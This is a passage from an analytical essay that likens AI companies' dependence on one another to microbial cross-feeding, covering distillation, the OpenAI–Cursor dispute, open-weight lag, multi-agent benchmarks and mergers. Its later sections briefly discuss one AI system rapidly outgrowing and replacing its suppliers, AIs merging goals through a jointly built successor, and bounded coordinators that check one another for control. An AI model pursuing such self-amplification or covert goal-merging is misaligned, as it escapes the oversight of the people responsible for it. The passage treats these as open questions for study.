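Whether a function is "lost" depends on which of these units one means. A code editor whose maker has never trained a model cannot write code by itself, and in that sense resembles an auxotroph. If a firm that trains models buys the editor, the combined firm has that ability, even though the editor's software has not changed. Similarly, a small model may contain few facts while its developer also sells a large one that contains many.

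### How much of a burden is a function?

*Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler 2025) makes the most explicit argument that generality is a burden. Eric Drexler, an engineer, has argued since 2019 that advanced AI could take the form of many coordinated services. He starts with the computing needed for training, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. To get the best result from a given amount of computing, a developer increases the text in proportion to the parameters, so a model ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much computing.

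The budget for training one 500-billion-parameter model would also cover 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Together, those 10,000 would have a hundred times as many parameters as the large model, and each would produce far more output per dollar.

The same rule gives a rough counterpart to B, the benefit of losing a gene in Morris and colleagues' model. If dropping one function let a developer cut a model's parameters by a tenth, training would need 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times as much computing, or 19 percent less. By comparison, *Prochlorococcus* saves about 0.2 percent of its iron by lacking catalase-peroxidase.

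In practice the saving is much less certain, because developers don't scale training text in proportion to parameters. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that recent models with published weights were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as was estimated to be best in 2022. If small models need that much and the large one does not, the budget in the example would train 500 of the smallest models, or only 5 of the middle size. Those 5 would have half as many parameters in total as the single large model.

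A function in a model does not occupy its own block of parameters that a developer can cut out. Drexler acknowledges that training one model on everything at once has worked unexpectedly well. Specialised models also need experts who can choose the data, judge the results and recognise the model's limits. Most of those experts work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments rather than at the companies that train large models. He thinks AI assistance will remove much of this obstacle.

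A cell makes its enzymes anew in every generation, whereas a developer trains a model once and then copies it for very little, though running each copy still uses computing power. Some of the resources a microbe needs for a pathway are fixed however much it produces, so making more of one product takes less per unit, which can favour specialists. In AI, training may be the largest fixed expense, and spreading it over more customers would then favour the model that serves the most, which may well be a generalist.

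### Using a tool or losing an ability

Drexler expects large general models to survive as coordinators, or orchestrators, which divide a task, send the parts to specialised models or ordinary software, and combine the results. One of his examples is Biomni, a biomedical research system from a Stanford group, in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

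Biomni depends on those databases, but its language model never had their contents to lose. The dependence is also mostly one-way, since researchers can use the databases without Biomni. Mutual dependence would require an orchestrator that had given up expertise in particular fields, and specialists that could not plan a task or decide when to act. Drexler thinks development is heading that way, and calls generality a specialty. His evidence that the industry was already reorganising in 2025 is weak, because much of it was an AI system's summary of another AI system's report, and he told readers not to cite its details as facts.

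Most tool use probably involves no loss of ability. A general model that calls a calculator keeps whatever arithmetic ability it had, much as Chuang's *E. coli* kept their adenine genes while *R. palustris* supplied adenine. If the calculator disappears, the system still works, but more slowly or less accurately.

A model that relies on an outside store for facts is a closer parallel to adaptive gene loss. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, so the model can answer without having memorised them. Drexler argues that, with this help, an orchestrator mainly needs to ask the right questions. He suggests filtering and rewriting its training text so that it never learns certain things, then giving it access only to chosen outside sources. This is partly for safety, since people could then control what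 information the system has. Bacterial gene loss has no equivalent of a designer withholding knowledge to control a system.

OpenAI's "mini" models give some indication of what is lost when a model is smaller. OpenAI made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) infers from their speed that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the originals. Human voters comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall.

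This is what we would expect if memorised facts take up many parameters and add little to most answers. But the mini models are smaller in every respect, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of missing facts from that of other weaknesses. Nor does it show that a search tool would compensate for either. OpenAI also offered both sizes, so the firm itself did not lose any capability.

A better test would follow D'Souza and Kost's competition experiments. A developer would train two models with the same amount of computing, one on ordinary text and one on text without certain facts, then compare their performance with and without access to a store of those facts. If losing the facts is adaptive, the model trained without them should do better than the other model when it can consult the store and worse when it cannot.

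Even then the loss would be easy to undo, unlike a bacterium's loss of a gene. A developer can keep a copy of an earlier model, as Lenski's group keeps frozen bacteria, and put it back into service. The developer can also add the missing facts to the model's input or train the model further.

### What leaks from a model

Distillation also looks like leakage, because a firm that sells answers cannot stop customers, who may include competitors, from keeping them. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from the outputs of its Claude models.

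Distillation takes modest amounts of text, which developers measure in tokens (words or parts of words). According to Epoch AI, a developer can distil DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion from Claude. How much ability a model gains through distillation depends on its size. The table gives the percentage of questions that R1 and several models distilled from it answered correctly on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one of advanced science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are those a model uses to produce each token.

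| Model | Active parameters (billion) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, largest | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests, so a single test can make distillation look much better or worse than it is. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model across a broad range of abilities with several times less computing. That would help the smaller companies but not close the gap, because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

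The analogy between distillation and leakage fails most clearly in what the receiver gets. A bacterium that takes up leaked adenine still cannot make adenine and will need more before it can divide again. A distilled model can perform the function on its own, so it would keep working if the original disappeared. In that respect distillation is closer to horizontal gene transfer, and it reduces dependence. The distilled model's developer depends on the original's developer only if it wants to match the next model by distillation too.

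A single leading AI developer could supply outputs to any number of followers, whereas microbial beneficiaries stop spreading when the leaked good runs short. A shortage could still arise if followers took so many customers that the leader could no longer pay for its next model.

If the Black Queen hypothesis applied, followers should also stop doing the work that leaders do for them, but so far they have not. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. Distillation also does not replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, so a follower that wants strong reasoning probably still has to build its own reinforcement learning systems.

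Finally, a developer can limit how much others benefit from its strongest models by keeping them to itself or offering them only to selected customers, whereas *Alteromonas* cannot stop nearby cells from benefiting when it removes peroxide.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it and train it further, and the developer cannot take back the copies. In this respect, open weights are a more lasting supply than a leaked vitamin, which runs out when the producer dies. But developers decide whether to publish each new model, and they change their minds. Meta argued for open models in 2024, later prepared to release its next generation as closed models, and by April 2026 reportedly planned to open some versions eventually. Baidu, a Chinese company, moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek published R1. A company that builds on open weights can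 keep using the models it has, but it has no guarantee of getting better ones.

The firms with the most computing power also benefit from other developers. Epoch AI points out that they can study and copy the methods of open developers, and that researchers move both ways between richer and poorer laboratories.

### Paid access and the Cursor case

Many products get their AI through paid access to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The supplier can refuse to sell, so this is trade rather than leakage. Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, shows what can happen when a supplier threatens to stop selling.

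OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years when SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted Cursor so it could compete with the coding tools of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and SpaceX and Cursor had been training a model together for several months before the purchase. The $60 billion deal closed on 14 August, and from then on OpenAI was supplying a product owned by a competitor.

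According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company notified SpaceX on 28 August that it intended to end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and 76 days was the longest notice it allowed. Existing models would remain available until the shutoff, but OpenAI would not provide future ones.

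OpenAI said it acted because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Forbes article that OpenAI links to describes that violation as distillation. OpenAI added that it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra. Musk also had a personal quarrel with OpenAI. He co-founded the company, left, and later sued it, and he had lost the case in May.

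According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, if OpenAI had cut off Cursor, programmers could still have used its models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly at standard prices.

The shutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it gave no new end date. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement covering its whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model it had been most concerned about. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Grok Build said it would keep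 offering models from several companies.

It is unclear why OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI credited technical progress by the two companies' teams. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch guessed, without confirmation, that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product that had just cost it $60 billion.

The case differs from cross-feeding because OpenAI could single out one customer and bargain over the terms, whereas a cell that leaks a vitamin into open water cannot withhold it from one neighbour while feeding the rest. But the dispute was still partly about leakage. OpenAI feared that a customer would break its terms again, and the new agreement is meant to limit leakage by restricting what SpaceX may do with the outputs.

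Cursor's dependence was also far from obligate. It had other suppliers and was helping to train a model of its own. Losing OpenAI's models would probably have hurt it with programmers who preferred them, but it might have recovered quickly if those programmers were willing to switch.

### Needing each other and needing the same thing

Two systems are mutually dependent only if each would suffer from losing the other. OpenAI and Grok Build may be mildly dependent on each other, if TechCrunch's guesses are right. Neither would have collapsed without the deal, whereas two auxotrophs that feed each other would collapse if separated in a medium without amino acids.

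AI companies also depend on the same suppliers of chips and data centres, which is different from depending on one another. Computing power is the closest thing they have to a limiting resource. Epoch AI considers it the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and notes that American export controls and weaker domestic chip production hold Chinese developers back.

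As with microbes that need the same partner, depending on the same suppliers does not stop one AI company from displacing another. If one of two companies that rent the same data centres fails, the other may gain, because more computing power becomes available. But shared dependence can make competitors fail together. A shortage of chips, for example, would slow both companies at once.

AI companies might coexist more easily if they ran short of different things, for example if chips limited one company and customers limited another. Hammarlund's *E. coli* strains coexisted in this way while sharing a *Salmonella* partner. If the companies were all short of chips, sharing a supplier would not help them coexist.

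Companies can also trade with their competitors. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, to use its data centres. Anthropic's coding tool competes with Grok Build. If the figure is right, SpaceX supplies a rival with the resource that rival most needs and earns money it can spend on its own models. The payments alone don't show that the two companies depend on each other, because Anthropic might easily rent elsewhere and SpaceX might easily find another tenant.

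### How fast can a capability come back?

A company that loses access to a model may be able to replace it. The lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights, is a rough sign of how quickly it could do so.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated this lag at four months on average, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counted as caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the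 estimate rose to six months.

The open models were 8 points behind on average. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released the previous August) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November). Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

A company that only buys access could switch to an open model almost at once, or rent another company's closed model, and would lose at most several months of progress. Cursor's 76 days of notice were shorter than the average time open models take to catch up, but it would have had something to offer without waiting for them to do so.

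The four-month figure probably understates the gap, and Epoch AI gives two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Leading companies also withhold some of their strongest models, which are therefore not in the index.

How far open models lag behind closed ones varies by skill. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in this field at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated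 that a newer version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber skills. In a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind.

The four-month figure from Epoch also doesn't measure how long a company would need to rebuild a capability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. Epoch's figure is a backward-looking gap. The two gaps are equal only if the follower now advances as fast as the leaders did, which depends on its computing power, its staff and how much help it gets from AI.

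Other evidence suggests that skilled teams can repeat a breakthrough within months once they know it is possible. Epoch AI mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. However, these were expert teams, and a company that has only bought access to AI models would first have to hire one.

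All of these followers also caught up while the leaders were still operating. They could see which approaches worked, hire people who had worked on them and, in some cases, train on the leaders' outputs. If distillation cuts the computing needed for a model to a third, a developer that lost access to those outputs would need nine months, on the same chips, for a training run that would have taken three.

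## Would AI systems that depend on one another stay plural, be replaced or merge?

AI companies buy models, chips and computing power from one another, and a company that loses a supplier can often find a substitute within months. In the longer run, many separately controlled systems might keep trading, one general system might take over the work of all the others, or separate systems might join under a single controller. Microbes have produced all three outcomes, and people were arguing over which to expect from AI long before today's systems existed.

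### Many systems that trade

Eric Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, made a detailed early case for plurality. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) outlines his idea of comprehensive AI services. One service might model the world, another plan and another make decisions, each with limited resources and a short-term goal. Some services would develop and train others. The services could be very capable together, although none would be on its own.

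The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view by thinking about trade. In 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected one project to leave the rest behind. Hanson argued that people underrate how much of their wealth depends on exchange, and that futurists keep imagining small groups that make everything for themselves. He cited Drexler, among others, for describing factories that would need far fewer suppliers than real ones do. Hanson expected AI developers to keep relying on ideas from elsewhere.

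J. Storrs Hall made a related argument the same year, summarised in an online discussion of the post *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*. He argued that the rest of the economy improves while an AI improves its own software, so the AI does better to specialise in what it does best and buy the rest. Hall added that AIs that think faster than people would gain more from trading with one another than with people, so a network of them could pull ahead as a group. The post itself warns that even slow, widely shared progress could be bad for people, since keeping them alive would become a less and less profitable use of resources.

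In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to AI agents, language models that work in steps, using tools and reacting to the results. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. To write a financial report, one agent might plan the job, another search for news and company filings, another extract the figures and another write code to analyse them. Frontier models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if frontier models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still be slightly cheaper. How far such a network spreads depends on how easily agents can connect, so Tomašev and colleagues consider shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol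 important.

Part of this case has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues noted, as a sign of how patchy AI skills are, that most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. Drexler concedes in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that in 2019 he had no idea how general language models would become, but he still expects the division of skills across a civilisation to reappear in any practical AI system.

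A patchwork also needs something to coordinate it. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues favour teams of deliberately limited agents because people can check and restrict them more easily. But they warn that a fully general coordinator with access to all the information and tools would recreate the single general system at a higher level. They propose limited coordinators that check one another, and accept some loss of general ability in exchange for control. A developer competing on ability alone has little reason to accept that loss.

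### One general system

Yudkowsky thought an AI might improve itself, with each gain making the next one easier. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability" lasting weeks or hours, after which one system could quickly develop technology that would take people decades. Such a system could soon make whatever it had been buying, so its earlier dependence on its suppliers would not protect them. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky* says an AI would find it far easier to speed up the work around it by copying itself than by speeding people up.

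So far no developer has pulled away like this, and open models trail the best closed ones by only months. This does not rule out a sudden jump once AI does most AI research, which is the situation Yudkowsky had in mind.

General models could also replace specialised ones gradually. A customer who rents computing time for a specialised model could use it to run another copy of a general model instead. The specialised model therefore survives only if it does more useful work per hour of computing or has something the general model lacks, such as private data.

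That would still leave several general models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell one, and they compete for the same chips and customers. Competitive exclusion implies that the most similar competitors are the least likely to coexist. A participant in the forum discussion *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?* hopes that superintelligent AIs and people could coexist as plankton species do. Hutchinson's favoured explanation for the plankton was that conditions change before any one species excludes the rest. Something similar may protect AI developers, because a rival can release a better model before all customers have moved to the current leader. That protection would end if one developer kept its lead for several years.

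### Does a team of agents beat one agent?

Drexler and Tomašev's team both assume that a group of specialised agents can do more than a single general agent with the same resources. Researchers tested this assumption repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and had their results joined by a program, agents directed by a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and teams that combined the last two methods. Kim and colleagues kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the total number of steps. The table shows the relative difference between each team's success rate and the single agent's.

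| Task | Single agent's success rate | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | above 45% for most models | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

On the sixth set, which involved typing commands into a computer terminal, separate agents gained 2 percent and a team with a coordinator lost 19 percent. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination on this set and on the software bugs, so small differences mean little.

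Agents can research different parts of a financial question at the same time, but crafting an object in Minecraft is a short chain of steps. A single agent did it by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that every agent could already see, then used much of its allowance on messages. Across all the tasks, extra agents tended to lower the success rate once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues' formula explained only 37 percent of the variation in success, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out cases.

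Many other studies unfairly compare a team, which calls the model many times, with a single model that answers once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies, comparing teams with a single model that answered several times and took the majority answer. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they did no better than the majority vote. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than a single model allowed repeated answers or an equal budget.

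One of the nine studies covered 14 pairings of a model and a test. A debate among five agents was right more often than a single answer (71.5 percent of the time against 67.0 percent), but less often than a vote on the five agents' first answers, before any discussion (74.7 percent).

Debate also takes a lot of computing because each agent has to read the others' answers. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, reading only the previous round's answers, and the answer makes up a share r of the text in one try, with the question making up the rest. The debate then uses as much text as

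K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate tries. For five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the questions (r = 0.5), that comes to 20 tries.

Debate can make good agents worse. Suppose that in each round an agent with the wrong answer switches to the right one 30 percent of the time, and an agent with the right answer abandons it 10 percent of the time. After one round, agents that start at 50 percent accuracy improve to 60 percent, but agents that start at 90 percent fall to 84, because so many of them have right answers to abandon. The break-even starting accuracy is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. This may be one reason for the ceiling that Kim and colleagues found, although their teams also used some of their steps to coordinate.

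Agents that all receive the same question have no extra evidence to give one another, just as two identical strains have nothing to feed each other, so talking is only another way of using computing power. But giving agents different evidence does not guarantee success. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence among debating agents, the agents beat a vote that used less computing, but they still scored below random guessing among four answers.

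The design of the team also matters. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six programs that build teams of agents automatically with a single model that answered five times and took a vote among its answers. The single model usually matched or beat the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Many of the teams did little more than hold the same kind of vote.

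The researchers then made a test that should suit teams, because the agents could split up the work. They had to find several investors' trades in large tables of share prices and work out who could reach a profit target first, and they could handle each investor separately. The automatic teams lost again. A team the researchers designed by hand did better for its cost than the single model, except when it ran on the older GPT-4o.

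*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports a narrower test, in which an automated search improved a single agent's success rate by 9.7 percentage points and a team's by 11.2 with the same number of model calls. The difference was well within chance. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only tied the single agent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that for agents that deal with users, choosing a team over a single agent needs to be justified.

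Teams of weak models do especially badly. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters steadily lost accuracy as more copies joined. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that GPT-5 alone, with voting, beat the most elaborate teams built on GPT-4o while using less than half as much text. Both results suggest that good organisation does not make up for a weaker model.

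Teams do have advantages when they reduce how much agents read or keep each agent's job short. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), a single agent that had to read every role's instructions on every call used roughly four times as much text as a team whose members read only their own. With a reasoning model, however, the single agent scored slightly higher, at 0.93 against 0.90. The team avoids the repeated instructions much as specialised microbes avoid maintaining a metabolic pathway.

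Theorists disagree about whether dividing long tasks among agents helps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes an argument by Tran and Kiela that a single agent outperforms several on the same budget because agents lose information when they summarise their work for one another. Such arguments assume that an agent's accuracy at each step does not depend on how much it has already read. If accuracy falls as the agent reads more, dividing the work may help. Researchers have completed a million-step task without error by splitting it into single steps. An agent that erred on average once in a million steps would complete such a task without error only 37 percent of the time, and one that erred once in 100,000 steps would do so about once in 22,000 attempts.

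These results bear only indirectly on whether AI systems will stay plural. Most of the teams consist of copies of one model, or models from one company, with different instructions and a single controller. No member has lost a function, so they are more like the cells of one body than like two auxotrophs. A company with a strong general model could use a team of copies for finance and a single copy for planning without needing anyone else's model. The most advanced models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models succeed alone more often, so teams may no longer help on some of these tasks.

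### Merging owners, goals and models

AI systems can merge in several ways. Their owners can merge, as when SpaceX bought Cursor, though Cursor's editor kept offering rivals' models. Systems with different goals can come to pursue the same ones. Developers can also combine models into one, or connect them so closely that neither works alone, and only this kind of merger resembles the origin of mitochondria.

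Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AGI would favour very large owners. Big companies gain by spreading fixed expenses, but coordinating people gets disproportionately harder as their number grows, because employees have their own aims and managers must supervise them. Most companies therefore stop growing at some size. If all the workers were AIs that faithfully carried out the chief executive's intentions, conflicts between their aims and the company's would nearly vanish. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AI should not run a whole economy. He suggested that some countries might nationalise everything under one AI to outcompete the rest.

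One gain that Dai lists comes from merging monopolies. Suppose that one company makes the only suitable chip, another sells the only service that runs on it, and each unit of the service uses up one chip. Neither has other expenses, and customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P. A merged company would do best by charging 50, which would sell 50 units and earn 2,500. If the companies stay separate, the chip maker does best by charging 50 per chip, and the service seller then does best by charging 75. They sell 25 units and earn 1,875 between them. The merger raises total profit and lowers the price because customers pay one markup instead of two.

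Dai's argument requires AI workers that reliably share the executive's aims, which no developer can yet guarantee. Shared aims also don't remove every difficulty of coordination. The agents in Kim and colleagues' teams had no competing interests, yet they did worse at planning than a single agent, partly because messages used up their steps. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because much useful knowledge is local and scattered among many people. AI could collect and use more of that knowledge than any planner has, which would strengthen Dai's case, but it is unclear how much more.

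AI may also make it easier to deal with outsiders. *The Death of the Middle* recounts the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that firms exist because finding prices, negotiating contracts and enforcing them all cost money. A firm grows when it can organise work more cheaply inside than by contracting for it, and shrinks when contracting is cheaper. Suppose a firm spends $8 to manage a task itself and would spend $10 to contract it out. If AI reduces these costs to $4 and $3, the firm should contract the task out, even though managing it inside has also become cheaper.

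Blockworks' *The Coasean Singularity is nigh* notes that when the internet made contracting easier, companies such as Apple and Nike outsourced more of their production. You On AI's *Coasean Singularity* describes an extreme in which AI agents search, bargain and enforce agreements so cheaply that large firms lose most of their purpose. Dai predicts the opposite. The disagreement is over which kind of expense AI will reduce more, and there is little evidence yet.

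Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's idea, explained why a firm might buy a supplier it depends on. Suppose a company has fitted its software to one AI model and would have to spend 6 million dollars to switch to another. The model's supplier can then raise its charges by nearly 6 million before the company would gain by switching. A contract could forbid this, but no contract anticipates everything, so the company may prefer to own the supplier. This reason is weak where switching is easy, so the shared standards that Tomašev and colleagues describe should discourage such mergers.

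Dai had also discussed how AIs could merge their goals without a purchase. Two AIs that might otherwise fight over resources could agree to pursue a compromise between their aims, perhaps by building a successor to carry it out. Each would have to verify what the other wanted and whether the successor would keep to the deal. If they could, everything they controlled would serve one set of aims, while the number of machines and legal owners stayed the same.

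The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government or one dominant AI. A singleton could therefore contain any number of specialised systems, including all of Drexler's services if they answered to one authority.

Drexler expects AI models to communicate less in text and more by passing one another the lists of numbers they use internally. Text is like a common pool of nutrients, since any model can read what any other writes. An internal connection has to fit particular models, which could make partners harder to replace, somewhat as an import route ties an organelle to its host. But Drexler adds that developers can connect separately trained models this way with small adjustments, so replacing a partner might still be easy.

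### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*, Nvidia has said that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform and have shared at least 3 million models. In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* gives the price as roughly $11.9 billion for investors and up to about $1 billion for employees who stay.

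Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says that Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* adds that officials are examining how Nvidia could use the platform to harm rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' models and chips.

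Williamson's explanation doesn't fit this purchase well, because Nvidia can make chips without Hugging Face. Nvidia probably benefits because people who download open models need chips to run them. The officials are concerned that developers who already need Nvidia's chips would also rely on Nvidia to distribute their models. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reports that Britain's competition authority had already warned that companies controlling critical inputs might restrict access to protect themselves. The authority had also counted more than 90 partnerships and investments among the same large companies.

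The purchase would merge two owners but leave the models separate. Anyone who has already downloaded an open model could keep running it. A biologist might compare Nvidia after the purchase to the owner of a flask in which other organisms grow, since the owner can decide what goes into it.

Governments can stop such purchases. In 2021, when Nvidia was trying to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, American, European and British authorities all took up the case, according to Next INpact's *Rachat d’ARM par NVIDIA*. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022. The outcome of the Hugging Face inquiry is uncertain, and NDTV notes that such investigations do not necessarily lead to lawsuits.

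### Humans and AI as one individual

Some biologists have asked whether AI could take part in a fusion like the one that produced the eukaryotic cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarises a paper in which Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. Humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI served as an information hub. They see early signs of this in people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get.

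Their idea concerns a human paired with an AI, so it does not directly support the prediction that AI systems will merge with one another. Rainey has since set out what such a pair would need. Today's language models persist and change through retraining, but they do not reproduce. They could alter human evolution without becoming part of a new individual. If AI systems did reproduce and vary, they could form partnerships with humans like those between symbionts and hosts, with similar conflicts of interest.

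Another possibility is that each child would receive an AI derived from the ones its parents used. Human–AI pairs would then have offspring pairs, and natural selection could act on the pair as a whole. This depends on the rule for passing the AI on, so the AI would not need to be part of the human body or genome. Two AI companies that merge have no such offspring, so it makes more sense to ask who controls the merged company.

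### What decides between the outcomes

Whether AI systems stay plural may depend partly on how easily each can regain a function it has given up. Dependence among AI developers is mostly reversible, like that of Chuang's *E. coli*. This helps companies survive the loss of a supplier, but it also helps a strong company do without its suppliers and replace them, much as auxotrophs that recovered their independence outlived their partners.

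AI companies differ from bacteria in how hard it is to regain a lost ability. Bacteria use few resources to regain a gene, but a company that knows exactly how to train a leading model may still be unable to afford the chips. If the cost of those chips keeps growing faster than the company's income, the company will in practice have lost the ability to train such models.

An AI company can refuse a customer, as OpenAI threatened to do to Cursor, whereas a microbial helper cannot stop leaking. A company that depends on a single seller may therefore face higher prices, exclusion or a takeover. Having several sellers protects the buyer but leaves no seller indispensable, as with microbes.

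Whether one AI system replaces several specialised ones depends mainly on how much it can do well. In the acetate example, the specialists lasted only because no strain did well on both foods. Drexler's training arithmetic suggests a similar trade-off for AI, but general models have kept improving at specialised work. Because developers can copy a trained model almost for free, bacterial trade-offs are a poor guide to how long specialised AI will last.

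Of the three outcomes, merger depends most on whether the AI systems are copies of one model. Tomašev and colleagues mention shared origin as a source of better coordination. But a cell's interests follow from its genes, whereas copies of a model can work for rival companies with opposing instructions, and separately built models could be given the same aim.

Copies of a model also tend to fail together. If a model gets 10 percent of questions wrong and a fifth of those errors occur in every copy, voting among copies cannot bring the error rate below 2 percent. If many companies relied on copies of one model, ownership would be plural, but a single flaw in the model could affect them all.

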